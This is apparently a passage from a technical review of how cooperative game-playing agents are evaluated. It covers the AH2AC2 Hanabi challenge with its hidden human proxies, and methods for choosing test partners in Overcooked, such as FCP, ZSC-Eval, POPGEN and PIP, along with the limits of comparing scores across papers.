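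The proxies stay on the organisers' server. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a private key for a single evaluation run. An appendix to the paper specifies 1,000 games for each number of players, so a team that enters both parts plays 2,000. During play, the interface sends the agent only what a player in its seat could see. In an optional second task, agents predict human actions in games that the organisers kept private.

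### Baseline scores with and without human data

The organisers tested several existing methods, and the table gives average scores with the proxies, with medians in brackets.

| Method | Human data used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 games | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
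| Other-play | None | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| The proxies' own recipe | 1,000 games | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a description of the conventions | No Hanabi training | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No Hanabi training | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Clone | 1,000 games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| *For reference:* best response to a clone | Full dataset | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |
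| *For reference:* the proxies | Full dataset | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

Off-belief learning trains agents in levels. At the first level, an agent infers nothing from earlier actions beyond what they directly reveal, and each later level learns to interpret the play of the level below. The organisers used a published fourth-level agent, which existed only for two-player games. Other-play stops agents from relying on arbitrary conventions, such as which colour stands for what. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a varied group of partners, here 36 self-play agents, each taken from four stages of its training.

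A mean far below the median indicates that a method either works or fails badly. Other-play had a two-player median of 19 but a mean of 13.91, because many games ended at or near zero. Training a best response to a clone gave a median only one point higher but a mean 5.5 points higher, so a user who can't tolerate failures would prefer it.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, has the highest three-player score among the entries that kept to the data limit, but it played only 100 games. If a fifth of its games scored zero and the rest scored 18, the standard error would be about 0.7, which is larger than its 0.6-point lead over the recipe used to train the proxies. Its results are also a poor guide to current models. Hayler and colleagues tested newer models in a small version of Hanabi and found that most failures happened because one player assumed a convention that the other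 did not follow. In Cat & Dog, more capable models did not reliably do better.

The organisers' announcement, AH2AC2 (the challenge's abbreviation), lists these baselines as the initial leaderboard. According to the organisers' *Welcome to the ah2ac2 Library Documentation*, the public leaderboard is on the challenge's website. No outside team appears to have reported a score for 2026 elsewhere.

### What a win without human data means

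Off-belief learning used no human games and still beat every method trained on 1,000 of them. This result is useful for someone with only a small set of human records, but it doesn't show that human data have little value. When the clone was trained on the full dataset, the score for best response to a clone rose from 19.41 to 22.59, above off-belief learning and almost level with the proxies themselves. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on how much data the organisers allow.

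The methods also differed in other ways. The off-belief agent had been trained in an earlier project, some agents had memory and others did not, and the organisers trained only one agent each for self-play and fictitious co-play. The closest to a controlled comparison is between ordinary self-play and best response to a clone, both of which used similar learning methods and networks without memory. Adding the clone as a training partner raised the two-player score by 9 points and the three-player score by 5.5.

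An agent can also use human knowledge that the data limit doesn't count. Adding a written description of the H-Group conventions to the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91. The H-Group publishes its conventions online, so the model may have seen them in pretraining even when the prompt left them out.

The prediction task ranked the agents very differently. Among the limited-data agents, the clone trained on 1,000 games was the best at predicting human actions but the worst partner for the proxies. Off-belief learning predicted less well but scored almost 19 points more with the proxies. Predicting human actions better than other agents is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for playing well with human-like partners. For the same reason, the proxies' own prediction accuracy is limited evidence that they are good stand-ins for people.

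### Do scores with proxies carry over to people?

All the checks on the proxies used recorded games between people or games between programs, so none involved a person playing with an unfamiliar agent, which is the situation the proxies are meant to represent. When an agent gives a strange hint, a person may become cautious, guess at a new meaning or stop trusting hints. The proxies can react too, because their choices depend on everything that has happened in the game, but nothing in the human records shows whether they react as a person would.

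The records also seem to over-represent successful games. The lowest score in the full set is 1, so no game ended at zero. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) examines 425 other two-player games from the same website, which averaged 18.5 points, compared with 23.1 in the proxies' two-player data. About a fifth of them scored below 13, the lowest score in the two-player games that entrants receive. The proxies may therefore have learned little about how people behave when a game is going badly, as it often does with a poor partner.

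Fukushima and Puphal also found that averages can hide the loss of a rare convention. For each card that someone played, they calculated the chance of failure from the hints and visible cards alone, then compared it with the actual failure rate. In one kind of finesse, people played a card with no hint on it immediately after a colour hint about another card. By this calculation, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did, so the players shared a convention.

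They then trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's open games. The clone kept the common convention that a fresh colour hint means "play this card". But when the hint was about a different card, its plays did no better than literal information predicted. Such plays make up only about 1% of the open games for colour hints, so a clone could lose the convention entirely with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

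This result doesn't show that the challenge's proxies have the same gap. The proxies were trained on about 60 times as many two-player games and then trained further, and Fukushima and Puphal found that cloning preserves more conventions as the data grow. In addition, their test paired the clone with an off-belief agent, which doesn't use the finesse. A person who read that agent's hint as a finesse would also have played the wrong card.

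Whether the proxies attempt finesses matters for the ranking because off-belief agents at any level rarely respond to one. If the proxies seldom attempt them, the leading method's score of 21.04 may be higher than it would get with H-Group players, who would expect it to understand finesses. The challenge also provides little evidence of how well agents would play with people who don't know the H-Group conventions. The two proxies for each number of players work well together, so the pool lacks the variety that Bard and colleagues wanted.

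Dizdarević and colleagues leave play with real people to future work, so the challenge has not yet tested its proxies or baseline agents with them. Such a test would be feasible. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played six rounds of Hanabi, two with another person and two with each of two artificial agents. A similar study could have people play with several challenge entrants and check whether the entrants rank in the same order as they do with the proxies, even if the scores themselves differ.

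### The price of secrecy

Keeping the proxies on a server prevents teams from tuning their agents directly against them. Allowing only a single run prevents a team from submitting many versions and reporting the luckiest, whereas teams in the 2023 Melting Pot contest could try up to 20 versions of their agents on some of the final scenarios. Registration in advance makes it harder to drop a bad result quietly.

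The protection is incomplete, though, because game logs from hanab.live are public and Dizdarević and colleagues published their training method and settings. A team could collect more human games, build its own approximate proxies and tune an agent against them. The organisers would struggle to detect this, so the limit on human data depends partly on the entrants' honesty.

Secrecy also makes the test harder to examine. Outside researchers can't run the finesse analysis on the proxies' own games without the organisers' help, or look inside a proxy to find out why it misread an entrant's hint. Entrants can study their own 1,000 games but can't replay a position with a different hint. Outsiders also can't repeat the baseline comparison, which matters because one of the organisers, Jakob Foerster, helped to develop both off-belief learning and other-play. There is no sign that this affected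 the scores, and the off-belief agent was older than the proxies.

If the server shuts down or the organisers replace the proxies, new agents can also no longer be compared with earlier ones on the same scale. No copy of Axelrod's first-round programs survives, and proxies held privately by a single host could be lost in the same way. The organisers could reduce this risk by depositing the proxies with a second institution and publishing each set after replacing it.

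## Choosing test partners for shared-reward games such as Overcooked

Human proxies are one kind of test partner for shared-reward games. Researchers have tried several others in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game that Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game in 2019. Two cooks in a small kitchen put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Both players receive the same reward for each soup, whoever delivers it.

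A shared reward removes the problem that spoiled the Melting Pot contest, where agents raised their scores by eliminating bots. In Overcooked, an agent that gets in its partner's way lowers its own score too. But the score measures the pair's joint performance. Eight soups could be the work of two competent cooks, or of one excellent cook whose partner mostly stands aside, so an agent's result depends heavily on its partner.

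### Three groups of artificial partners, then people

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) asked whether an agent could learn to cook with people without training on human play. They used five kitchens that call for different kinds of coordination. In one, the players block each other unless both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. In another, one player can reach only the tomatoes and dishes, and the other only the pot and the serving counter.

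They compared ordinary self-play with three other training methods:

- **Population play:** 32 agents train together in random pairs.
- **Behavioural cloning play:** an agent practises with a clone of human players.
- **Fictitious co-play (FCP):** 32 self-play agents train separately, and the researchers keep an untrained, a half-trained and a finished version of each. A new agent then learns the best response to all 96.

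The finished agents played with three held-out groups. The first was a human proxy, cloned from recorded games that were not used to train the behavioural-cloning agent's partner. The second was 60 self-play agents, covering five random seeds, four network designs and three levels of training. The third was five untrained agents that were also among the 60.

FCP delivered the most soups with every group of partners. It averaged 10.6 per game with the human proxy, 11.2 with the self-play agents and 8.6 with the untrained ones. When Strouse and colleagues left the untrained and half-trained versions out of its training, these averages fell to 4.7, 6.9 and 1.0.

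Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and, after every two games, said which of the two partners they preferred. FCP again delivered the most soups, and training it without the less-trained partners again made it much worse. Behavioural cloning play beat self-play both with the human proxy and with people. The two kinds of test therefore produced the same winner and the same results on these two comparisons, though the researchers did not calculate how closely the full rankings matched.

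Participants clearly preferred behavioural cloning play to population play, even though the two delivered similar numbers of soups with people, so deliveries did not capture everything people cared about. Some participants complained of partners that got "stuck" until the participant moved out of the way.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks because the artificial tests, unlike the test with people, were not fully held out. Strouse and colleagues used them to decide which agents to try with people. They also trained FCP agents with groups of 4 to 128 self-play agents, compared how they scored when paired with the human proxy, and settled on groups of 32. Increasing the group size from 4 to 32 raised the average score from 8.4 soups to 10.6.

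### Objections to the usual test partners

FCP trained with self-play agents at three skill levels, and one of its test groups was self-play agents at the same three levels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, object to tests of this kind because a new random seed doesn't necessarily produce a new way of playing. They compared populations that one method had produced with different seeds, settings and network designs, and found that the agents behaved much alike. Testing with such partners favours whichever algorithm trained with the same type. This advantage can't fully explain FCP's win, since FCP also did best with people.

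In cross-play between competing algorithms, a competitor may also meet agents it trained with, or even itself. Dropping those pairings would fix this, but the competitors would then no longer face the same partners. If one agent is unusually easy to work with, for example, all its rivals benefit from playing with it, while it plays only with harder partners.

Wang and colleagues also criticise the average return because it combines the tested agent's skill with its partner's. A low return may be the best any agent could get with a partner that seldom does anything useful. A plain average also gives the most weight to partners with which high returns are possible.

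They also think that human proxies are not varied enough, and that scripted partners take a lot of work and are hard to extend to new games. They consider people the ideal test partners, but impractical for routine use.

### Making partners with particular habits

ZSC-Eval is a set of tools for producing test partners, choosing among them and scoring the results. The first step is to train partners with different habits by changing their reward:

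partner's reward = game reward + w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + …

Each e records an event, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each w is a weight that makes the event attractive or unattractive to the partner. With a weight of −20 on delivery, a partner may cook but leave the serving to others. Wang and colleagues limit the weights to between −20 and 20 and allow at most three nonzero weights, which rules out very odd behaviour. The game reward stays in the formula so that partners don't learn to sabotage the kitchen.

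A second agent trains alongside each partner and receives only the ordinary game reward. It learns to do the jobs the partner neglects, and so becomes an approximate best response to that partner. Wang and colleagues produced up to 194 candidate partners this way. They discarded any that could not deliver a soup even when paired with its best response.

Many of the remaining candidates require the same behavior from a teammate. One partner may prefer filling the pot and another may avoid serving, but both leave the tested agent to collect and deliver the soup, so including both would count one skill twice. Wang and colleagues therefore select partners whose best responses differ, rather than partners that differ from one another.

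To measure this, they count how often each event happens when a best response plays with its partner. The counts form a vector. To get the similarity of two best responses, they take the dot product of the vectors, which means they multiply the matching counts and add the results. The determinant of the matrix of these similarities measures the variety of the whole group. For two vectors, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram they span. It is zero if one vector is a multiple of the other, and it grows as the vectors point in more different directions. For more than two vectors, it is a squared volume.

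Suppose the only events are putting an ingredient in the pot and serving a soup. The best responses to partners X, Y and Z have counts of (10, 0), (9, 1) and (0, 10).

| Pair of partners | Calculation | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 100 × 82 − 90² | 100 |
| X and Z | 100 × 100 − 0² | 10,000 |

X and Z make the better test because one requires a teammate that fills the pot and the other requires one that serves. Almost 200 candidates form too many possible groups to check, so the software samples groups at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best one it finds. Wang and colleagues then add a less-trained version of each selected partner, which earns about half as much when paired with the same best response. The final test has 20 or 30 partners, depending on the kitchen.

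The method can only produce variety in the events someone has listed. The list for Overcooked includes movement but not its direction, so the method would not deliberately produce one partner that circles the kitchen clockwise and another that circles it counterclockwise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designing the events takes careful work and thorough knowledge of the game, and that no list is likely to be complete.

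### Scoring against the best response

The best responses also provide a yardstick. For each partner, the relative score, which Wang and colleagues call Best Response Proximity, is

relative score = (return of the tested agent with the partner) / (return of the best response with the same partner)

This resembles the use of an exploiter to scale Melting Pot scores, except that there is no random agent to fix the lower end.

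Suppose two agents each play with a skilled partner and a clumsy one. The best response earns 200 with the skilled partner and 40 with the clumsy one.

| Agent | Return with skilled partner | Return with clumsy partner | Average return | Relative scores | Average relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 8 | 84 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 120 | 32 | 76 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 |

A has the higher average return, but B has the higher relative score because it gets most of the return possible with the clumsy partner. Both rankings are valid, and which one to use depends on the goal. A is the better choice for making the most soup with equal numbers of both kinds of partner, but the relative score is more informative for a researcher who wants to know which agent adapts better to its partners.

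Wang and colleagues discard the top and bottom quarters of the scores across partners and average the rest. This makes the result less sensitive to a few unusual values, but it can also hide failures. An agent that scores 0.9 with six partners and 0 with two others gets 0.9 by this method, compared with a plain average of about 0.68. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, but that range would not reveal the two failures either.

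### Results in cooking and football

Wang and colleagues tested seven algorithms in nine Overcooked kitchens: self-play, FCP, and five methods that vary the training partners in other ways. MEP rewards a population for acting in varied ways, and TrajeDi rewards it for producing different sequences of play. COLE gradually adds agents to its population that are meant to overcome failures of cooperation within it. E3T mixes the agent's own policy with random moves, and HSP trains with partners that have hidden preferences.

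The algorithms were ranked by relative score in each kitchen, with three sizes of training population. HSP came first in 48% of these rankings, MEP in 30% and FCP in 4%. FCP most often placed third, and self-play came last in 81% of the rankings.

Some of the most widely used kitchens were poor tests. In one, each player can reach only half the equipment, and in another, each can make soup alone. The algorithms scored about the same in both, and even self-play did well. Differences grew when Wang and colleagues added kitchens where players have to pass ingredients in both directions or share a narrow corridor, and when they introduced several recipes. The algorithms' relative scores were also lower with the more skilled half of the test partners. Average returns could easily hide this, since a skilled partner raises the return even when the tested agent falls far short of what is possible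 with that partner.

HSP may have come first partly because it trains with partners similar to those in the test. Its training partners have rewards that depend on events, and Wang and colleagues note that they built their test partners in much the same way. They also built their software on HSP's code. Their test selects partners and limits their rewards differently, but HSP still has the advantage of training with the kind of partner it will meet, which Wang and colleagues object to in tests with self-play partners.

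The football test used a drill in which three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. Each algorithm's agents played in 168 combinations with six test partners.

| Algorithm | Relative score | Goals per game |
|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| HSP | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| COLE | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| E3T | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Self-play | 0.20 | 0.09 |

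The confidence intervals of the top five overlap, so the test separates them from self-play but hardly from one another. Goals and relative scores also produce almost the same order, so the new measure made little difference here.

### How closely the rankings matched people's results

Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university platform and had usable data from 145. Each played 14 games of about a minute, with seven agents in two kitchens. The published comparison covers five of the algorithms. The last column below gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

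| Kitchen and test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit, people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
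| Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit, human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit, self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

In both kitchens, ZSC-Eval matched the rankings from play with people at least as well as the alternatives did. It tied with the human proxy in Coordination Ring and beat it only in Counter Circuit, where the proxy swapped HSP and MEP. The self-play partners were clearly the worst guide, especially in Counter Circuit, where COLE ranked first with them but fourth with people.

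Five algorithms are too few for these correlations to mean much on their own. Self-play was last in every row. A test that placed it last and ordered the other four at random would have an average correlation of 0.5, and a correlation of at least 0.9 one time in six.

The human results slightly reduce the doubt about HSP. In Counter Circuit, HSP was the best of the five with people, so familiar test partners don't fully explain its high score there. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked one place higher in ZSC-Eval than with people, but it also ranked one place higher with the human proxy than with people.

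### Four scripted partners in each game

Researchers in 2026 still choose test partners in very different ways. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) used a language model to describe varied styles of play and then write a program for each. The researchers trained an agent called PopPlay with these programs and tested it in four games, including Overcooked. For each game, they specified four scripted test partners in advance, without using a language model.

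PopPlay had the highest average in all four games. It also did best with 14 of the 16 partners, though two of those results were ties at the published precision. In Overcooked, the best algorithm depended on the partner. PopPlay's closest rival there was CoMeDi, which trains with partners that follow deliberately incompatible conventions.

| Overcooked partner | PopPlay | CoMeDi | Self-play | FCP | MEP |
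|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads the pot with onions | 36 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Loads the pot and starts it | 341 | 81 | 242 | 150 | 113 |
| Waits for the soup and serves | 53 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | 121 | 86 | 63 | 41 | 34 |
| **Average without the third partner** | 47 | 88 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

PopPlay leads only because of the partner that loads the pot and starts it. Without that partner, CoMeDi would have won by a wide margin. The two partners that serve are also very similar, and every algorithm either scored about the same with both or did well with both. With only four partners, adding or removing one can change which algorithm wins, as a single entry could in Axelrod's tournaments.

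Teiletche and colleagues did not train best responses, so nobody can calculate true relative scores from their results. As a rough substitute, one can divide each score by the highest that any of the five algorithms earned with the same partner. PopPlay then averages 0.71 and CoMeDi 0.64, a much smaller lead for PopPlay than in the raw averages of 121 and 86.

The table also shows why Teiletche and colleagues report the result with each agent's worst partner, which Wang and colleagues' method would tend to discard. Self-play and FCP agents earned nothing with either partner that serves, because their training partners had mostly fetched the onions and they had never needed to fetch any themselves. PopPlay had the highest worst-partner average, at 31, but its standard deviation across training runs was 45.

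Wang and colleagues' objection to familiar partners applies less strongly here. PopPlay trained with programs that each stick to a described role, and its test partners were also programs that stick to a role. The language model never saw the test roles, but the other algorithms had trained with neural networks, which may behave less like the test partners than PopPlay's training programs do. Teiletche and colleagues ran no tests with people and say a human study is still necessary.

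### Twelve selected partners and three Melting Pot bots

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) follow ZSC-Eval more closely in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. Their agent, PIP, sees only the area around itself and has to guess where its partner is and what the partner is doing. They tested it in Overcooked and in Burrito, a related cooking game.

For Burrito, they defined nine habits in three groups of three. Each candidate partner's reward encourages or discourages each habit in one group, which gives eight combinations per group and 24 candidates in all. For Overcooked, they took the event list from ZSC-Eval and trained 60 candidates. In each game, they chose 12 candidates by the determinant method, and each tested agent played from both starting positions.

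PIP had the highest average return in both games. In Overcooked it scored 402, against 350 for GAMMA and 326 for GOAT. Yang and colleagues had trained a best response to every candidate to select the partners, so they could also have reported scores relative to those best responses. Without relative scores, a reader can't tell whether 402 is close to the highest return possible with these partners.

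Yang and colleagues also tested the agents in a two-player version of a Melting Pot mining game with three of the suite's own bots: a cooperator, a defector and a mixed type. PIP scored 214, GAMMA 171 and GOAT 153. The score was the tested agent's own reward and one of the partners was a defector, so this test differs from Overcooked, where both players share a reward. Yang and colleagues caution that the results can't be compared directly with those from the other benchmarks because they used official bots. The order of the runners-up also varied between games, with GAMMA beating GOAT in Overcooked and the mining game but GOAT doing better in three of the four Burrito kitchens.

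They also asked 66 people to play Burrito with the three agents. People earned the most with PIP and ranked it first most often. The same agent therefore won with artificial partners and with people, as in the experiments of Strouse and colleagues, but a comparison of three agents is a limited check on the selected partners.

### Self-play, cross-play and pairings across methods

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pair an agent with copies of itself, with agents from other training runs of the same method, and with agents trained by different methods. They also test with human proxies and people.

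One of their games shows how much the first two scores can differ. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different destination. The destinations can be assigned in 24 ways, and a team trained together needs only one.

| Method | With copies of itself | With other runs of the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 990 | 77 |
| FCP | 987 | 236 |
| GAMMA | 943 | 146 |
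| E3T | 990 | 131 |
| MEP | 960 | 128 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 982 | 957 |

State-Blocked Coordination, Kang and colleagues' own method, trains an agent with partners that lose points for getting close to certain states, so the partners have to find other ways to do the task. It was the only method that kept almost all of its score when agents from separate runs played together.

However, each method in the last column met different partners, because it was paired with its own agents from other runs. If every run of a method learned the same way of dividing up the destinations, that method would score perfectly in both columns but could still fail with every outside partner. Pairing agents from different methods tests for this, but it brings back the overlap that Wang and colleagues describe, because several methods train with similar self-play partners. The average also changes whenever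 someone adds another method to the comparison.

The methods also received unequal training. Kang and colleagues followed the original implementations, so they trained GAMMA for 100 million steps and a method called CEC for 3 billion, while the others had 30 million. They also tuned their own method separately for each game. Because the gap in this table is large, these differences matter less than they would for a close result.

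### Whether scores from separate papers can be compared

All five groups of researchers used Overcooked, but they measured different things.

| Researchers | Kitchens | Main test partners | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | Five | Human proxy, self-play agents, untrained agents, people | Soups delivered |
| Wang and colleagues | Nine | 20 or 30 partners with trained habits | Relative score |
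| Teiletche and colleagues | One large room | Four scripted partners | Reward, including points for subtasks |
| Yang and colleagues | One, with a restricted view | 12 partners with trained habits | Reward |
| Kang and colleagues | Five | Agents from the same and other methods, human proxies, people | Reward and the gap between self-play and cross-play |

The raw numbers from PopPlay (121) and PIP (402) can't be compared because they come from different kitchens with different partners, reward rules and fields of view.

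Comparing how much new agents beat FCP by doesn't reliably solve this problem, because the FCP agents differ between papers. All five groups tested FCP, though Yang and colleagues did so only in Burrito. Strouse and colleagues trained theirs for a billion steps with 96 partners, while Teiletche and colleagues trained theirs for 4 million steps with 12 in their Overcooked experiments. As with the conflicting QMIX scores in StarCraft, FCP's drop from first place in 2021 to fourth of five in 2026 could come from the new rivals, the new partners or the much shorter training.

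Relative scores are easier to compare across studies than raw scores because they account for differences between partners, but they still depend on how good the best responses are. If the highest possible reward with a partner is 200, an agent that gets 120 should score 0.6. If a laboratory's training finds a best response that gets only 160, the same agent scores 0.75. A laboratory with less computing power could therefore report higher scores.

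Using the same method to produce partners doesn't make scores comparable either. Yang and colleagues used ZSC-Eval's events and selection method but trained their own candidates, so their 12 partners are not the ones that Wang and colleagues used. For scores to be comparable, laboratories would have to share the finished partners and the return of each partner's best response, and test in the same kitchens under the same rules.

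Until then, results that recur with very different partners are more dependable than any single score. Self-play was the weakest method with people in the studies by Strouse and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. It also came last by a wide margin in football and had the lowest cross-play score in the destination game. In the Overcooked test by Teiletche and colleagues, self-play finished ahead of FCP and MEP, but it scored nearly all its points with the partner that loads and starts the pot.
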